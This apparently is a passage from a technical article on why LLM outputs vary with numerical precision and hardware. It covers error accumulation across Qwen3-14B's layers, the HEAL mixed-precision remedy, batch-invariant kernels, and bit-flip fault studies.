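| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The DeepSeek model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, which helps explain its large variation on AIME. AIME also has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the variation was about 1 point, even though over 90% of the model's answers differed somewhere between settings in bfloat16. In float32, only 2.2% differed.

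In bfloat16, the length of the DeepSeek model's answers to the same AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with 119 for Llama. The difference partly reflects the length limits, which were 32,768 tokens for reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual results change. Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B the same 100 mathematics problems in bfloat16 and float16. It solved nine problems only in bfloat16 and ten others only in float16, so 19% of the results changed, but accuracy was 27% in bfloat16 and 28% in float16. With Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the problems, 2% of the results changed.

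Outputs can also differ in text but give the same result. Across six models, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs, only 26.2% matched exactly, but 97.6% had the same outcome when tested.

### Tracing the error through Qwen3-14B

In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026), Zhu, Thai and colleagues measured how numerical error builds up inside Qwen3-14B and four other open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They generated reference answers in float32 on an NVIDIA H100. They then ran each model in lower precision, but fed it the reference tokens instead of its own choices, a technique called teacher forcing. Both runs read the same text, so any difference between their internal vectors is numerical error.

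The attention part of a layer has two inputs: the vector H from the layer below and the cache C, which holds results from earlier tokens. Let F be the exact calculation, F_p the low-precision one, and Ĥ and Ĉ the inputs with their existing errors. The total error is then the sum of three parts:

- F_p(Ĥ, Ĉ) − F(Ĥ, Ĉ), the error newly added by this layer
- F(Ĥ, Ĉ) − F(Ĥ, C), the error inherited from earlier tokens
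- F(Ĥ, C) − F(H, C), the error inherited from earlier layers

The three parts add up to F_p(Ĥ, Ĉ) − F(H, C) because the middle terms cancel. The feed-forward part of a layer doesn't read the cache, so it has only new error and error from earlier layers.

Zhu and colleagues estimated these parts from 32 medical questions. They fitted lines relating the error a layer adds to the errors that enter it, and counted the intercept, the error predicted when none enters, as new. They then worked backwards from the output to divide the final error among the layers. For example, if 30% of the error after the last layer is new, that layer is assigned 30% of the final error. If 20% of the error after the previous layer is new, the previous layer is assigned 20% of the remaining 70%, or 14%.

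In bfloat16, Qwen3-14B's mean squared error grew exponentially with depth. Some layers contributed much more than others, and the first layers contributed little.

Part of this growth could come from larger new errors in the later layers, so it does not prove that the layers amplify the errors they receive. The measurements are of absolute error, and the residual stream of a Pre-LN transformer usually grows with depth. Suppose the stream grows by 5% per layer, and each layer adds an independent rounding error in proportion to the stream's size. Over 40 layers, the squared error would grow more than 400-fold, even if every layer passed earlier errors through unchanged.

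### Where the new error comes from

Most operations in these models calculate in float32 and round only their results to 16 bits. Zhu and colleagues imitated this final rounding in an otherwise float32 calculation and found that it accounts for nearly all the new error. The exception was attention, where the software also rounded some numbers during the calculation.

They conclude that differences between processors come from this final rounding and not from the arithmetic. But their experiment compares bfloat16 with float32. Two bfloat16 processors apply the same rounding rule, so identical sums would give identical rounded results. Adding in a different order produces a small difference, which rounding to 16 bits can then make thousands of times larger, as in the example with two sums near 1.

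### How small the error must be

To find out how much error it takes to change a model's answers, Zhu and colleagues had the models answer 200 questions from US medical licensing exams at 24 levels of precision. They counted an answer as flipped if the final choice differed from the float32 reference. Almost no answers flipped when the error in the last hidden state was below a certain level, but the share rose steeply above it.

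Even 1% of the bfloat16 mean squared error was above this threshold, so correcting only the one or two worst layers is not enough. Removing 99% of the squared error still leaves a typical error one tenth as large as before, because the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

A larger test, with 4,500 questions on medicine, law and finance, suggests a more gradual relationship. The table shows the errors and flipped answers for Qwen3-14B, averaged over two NVIDIA GPUs and one AMD GPU. Zhu and colleagues propose HEAL as a remedy, and its two partial versions omit some of the corrections. The last column gives the time per generated token relative to bfloat16, with the range over all five models and three GPUs.

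| Method | Mean squared error | Its square root | Flipped answers | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.036 | 8.03% | 1 |
| float16 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0051 | 3.84% | not reported |
| HEAL, basic version | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0026 | 1.36% | 0.99–1.17 |
| HEAL, basic version with attention | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0012 | 0.92% | 1.06–1.50 |
| HEAL, full version | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00011 | 0.07% | 1.70–2.20 |
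| float32 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000013 | 0.01% | 4.16–13.11 |

There is no sharp threshold in these figures. Between full HEAL and the version with attention, the typical error grows about tenfold and the share of flipped answers 13-fold. If margins are spread evenly near zero, the two should grow roughly in proportion, because an error ten times smaller affects only a tenth as many close choices. The threshold in the smaller test may partly reflect its size, since one flipped answer out of 200 is already 0.5%.

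These rates measure how often each run disagrees with the float32 reference, not how often two processors disagree with each other. If two processors each disagree with the reference on 0.07% of the questions, they can disagree with each other on at most 0.14%. In bfloat16, the same bound is 16%.

Many of the flips that remained at high precision occurred on questions where the model switched back and forth between options or never reached a conclusion. The models' overall accuracy did not change systematically with HEAL.

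### The cost of more precision

Running everything in float32 almost eliminated flipped answers but made each token take 4.2 to 13.1 times as long. The H100 multiplies bfloat16 numbers 14.8 times as fast as float32 ones, and float32 also doubles the memory for the cache. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full float32 but remains slow because the arithmetic is still in float32. Zhu and colleagues used LayerCast for their float32 timings.

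HEAL (Hybrid Error Alleviation) gets extra precision from fast 16-bit hardware. It keeps the residual stream in float32 and splits each input to a matrix multiplication into two float16 numbers. For example, 1.0003 rounds to 1 in float16, which leaves a remainder of 0.0003. HEAL multiplies this remainder by 1,024 and stores it as a second float16 number. It then multiplies both numbers by the weights, divides the second result by 1,024 and adds it to the first.

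For attention, HEAL stores the cached numbers as 16-bit integers with a shared scale. Integers are evenly spaced, while floating-point formats use many of their values for numbers very close to zero. Using integers therefore reduces the rounding error for most of the numbers attention uses, without needing much more memory.

HEAL adds 70 to 120% to the time per token, and much of the increase comes from the second multiplication. On an H100, Qwen3-14B takes 41.7 milliseconds per token in bfloat16, 91.7 with HEAL and 546.5 in float32. The basic version adds at most 17% to the time per token and still prevents most flips.

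Du and colleagues tried a remedy that takes less computation, recalculating the final token scores in float32 only when the margin is below 0.001. The recalculation occurred at about 1% of steps and added less than 4% to the running time. On the mathematics problems, it raised the share of TinyLlama's answers that were identical in bfloat16 and float16 from 41% to 63%. It cannot undo differences that have already built up in the hidden state, and it no longer helped at batch sizes of 8 or more.

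### Batch-invariant computation

Thinking Machines Lab instead removed the source of the difference. Its batch-invariant programs add the numbers for a request in the same order regardless of how many other requests the server is processing. In attention, for instance, they divide the cache into blocks of fixed size. With blocks of 256 tokens, a cache of 1,000 tokens becomes three full blocks and one of 232, even when more cores are free.

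With these programs, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. Generating 1,000 short texts with Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26, but the lab had put little effort into making the programs fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the approach.

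Identical results can also help in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another uses them to update the model. Rounding differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training unless the lab corrected for this mismatch. When both programs gave results that were identical to the last bit, training ran smoothly without the correction.

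Batch-invariant computation doesn't make the model less sensitive, so a new source of rounding differences can still decide near-ties between tokens. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the same batch-invariant program can give different results on another type of GPU. HEAL, by contrast, reduces the differences between GPU types as well, though it doesn't make results identical.

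### Why most injected faults did little damage

A study of hardware faults seems to contradict the idea that errors grow. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three models with about 4 to 8.5 billion parameters, as radiation or worn-out hardware can. In one test, they corrupted one activation in a chosen block while the model computed the first token of its answer to a multiple-choice question.

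Without faults, Phi-3.5-mini answered 85.2% of the questions in one test correctly. Accuracy fell to between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in one of its first 29 blocks, and to between 80.2% and 80.4% with a fault in one of the last three. The other two models also did worst when the fault was in the last three or four blocks. Huang and colleagues conclude that later layers partly correct earlier errors. The correction is far from complete, since even the early faults lowered Phi's accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Huang and colleagues inferred the correction from accuracy and did not measure whether the error inside the model shrank.

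The contrast arises partly because rounding disturbs every number in every layer, while a bit flip changes only one number, often slightly. For a vector of 4,096 entries of similar size, rounding every entry to bfloat16 once changes the vector by about 0.17% of its norm. Flipping any one of the lowest seven bits of a single float16 entry changes the vector by at most 0.1% of its norm.

An average over random bit flips mixes many harmless faults with a few disastrous ones. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a float16 number turns 0.01 into about 655. On a test of yes-or-no questions, such flips reduced Phi's accuracy to 62.8%, while flips of any other bit left it above 80%. The same flip in bfloat16 multiplies a small number by about 3 × 10³⁸, which helps explain why bfloat16 recovered worst from faults.

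Another difference is that Huang and colleagues reported accuracy, while Zhu and colleagues counted every answer that changed. Rounding mostly changes answers the model was already unsure about, so newly wrong and newly right answers tend to balance. In a version of Qwen3-14B compressed to 4-bit weights, 5.8% of the medical answers flipped, but accuracy changed by only 0.8 points.

The margin between the top two candidate tokens probably matters too. In the multiple-choice tests, the first token decided the answer, so a fault could change the answer only by changing that token. Qwen3-14B typically wrote about 750 tokens before giving a medical answer, and a fault could redirect the reasoning at any token where the top two candidates were nearly tied.

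The two studies agree on the role of the early layers. Zhu and colleagues removed HEAL's extra protection for attention from the first 14 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, and the share of flipped answers rose only from 0.92% to 1.01%. An early error may fade because later layers correct it, or because the residual stream grows and makes it relatively smaller. The total error can still grow with depth, since every layer adds new rounding errors. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *TAO* that small deviations in single operations did not naturally compound, though they worked in float32, where each rounding error is about 65,000 times smaller than in bfloat16.
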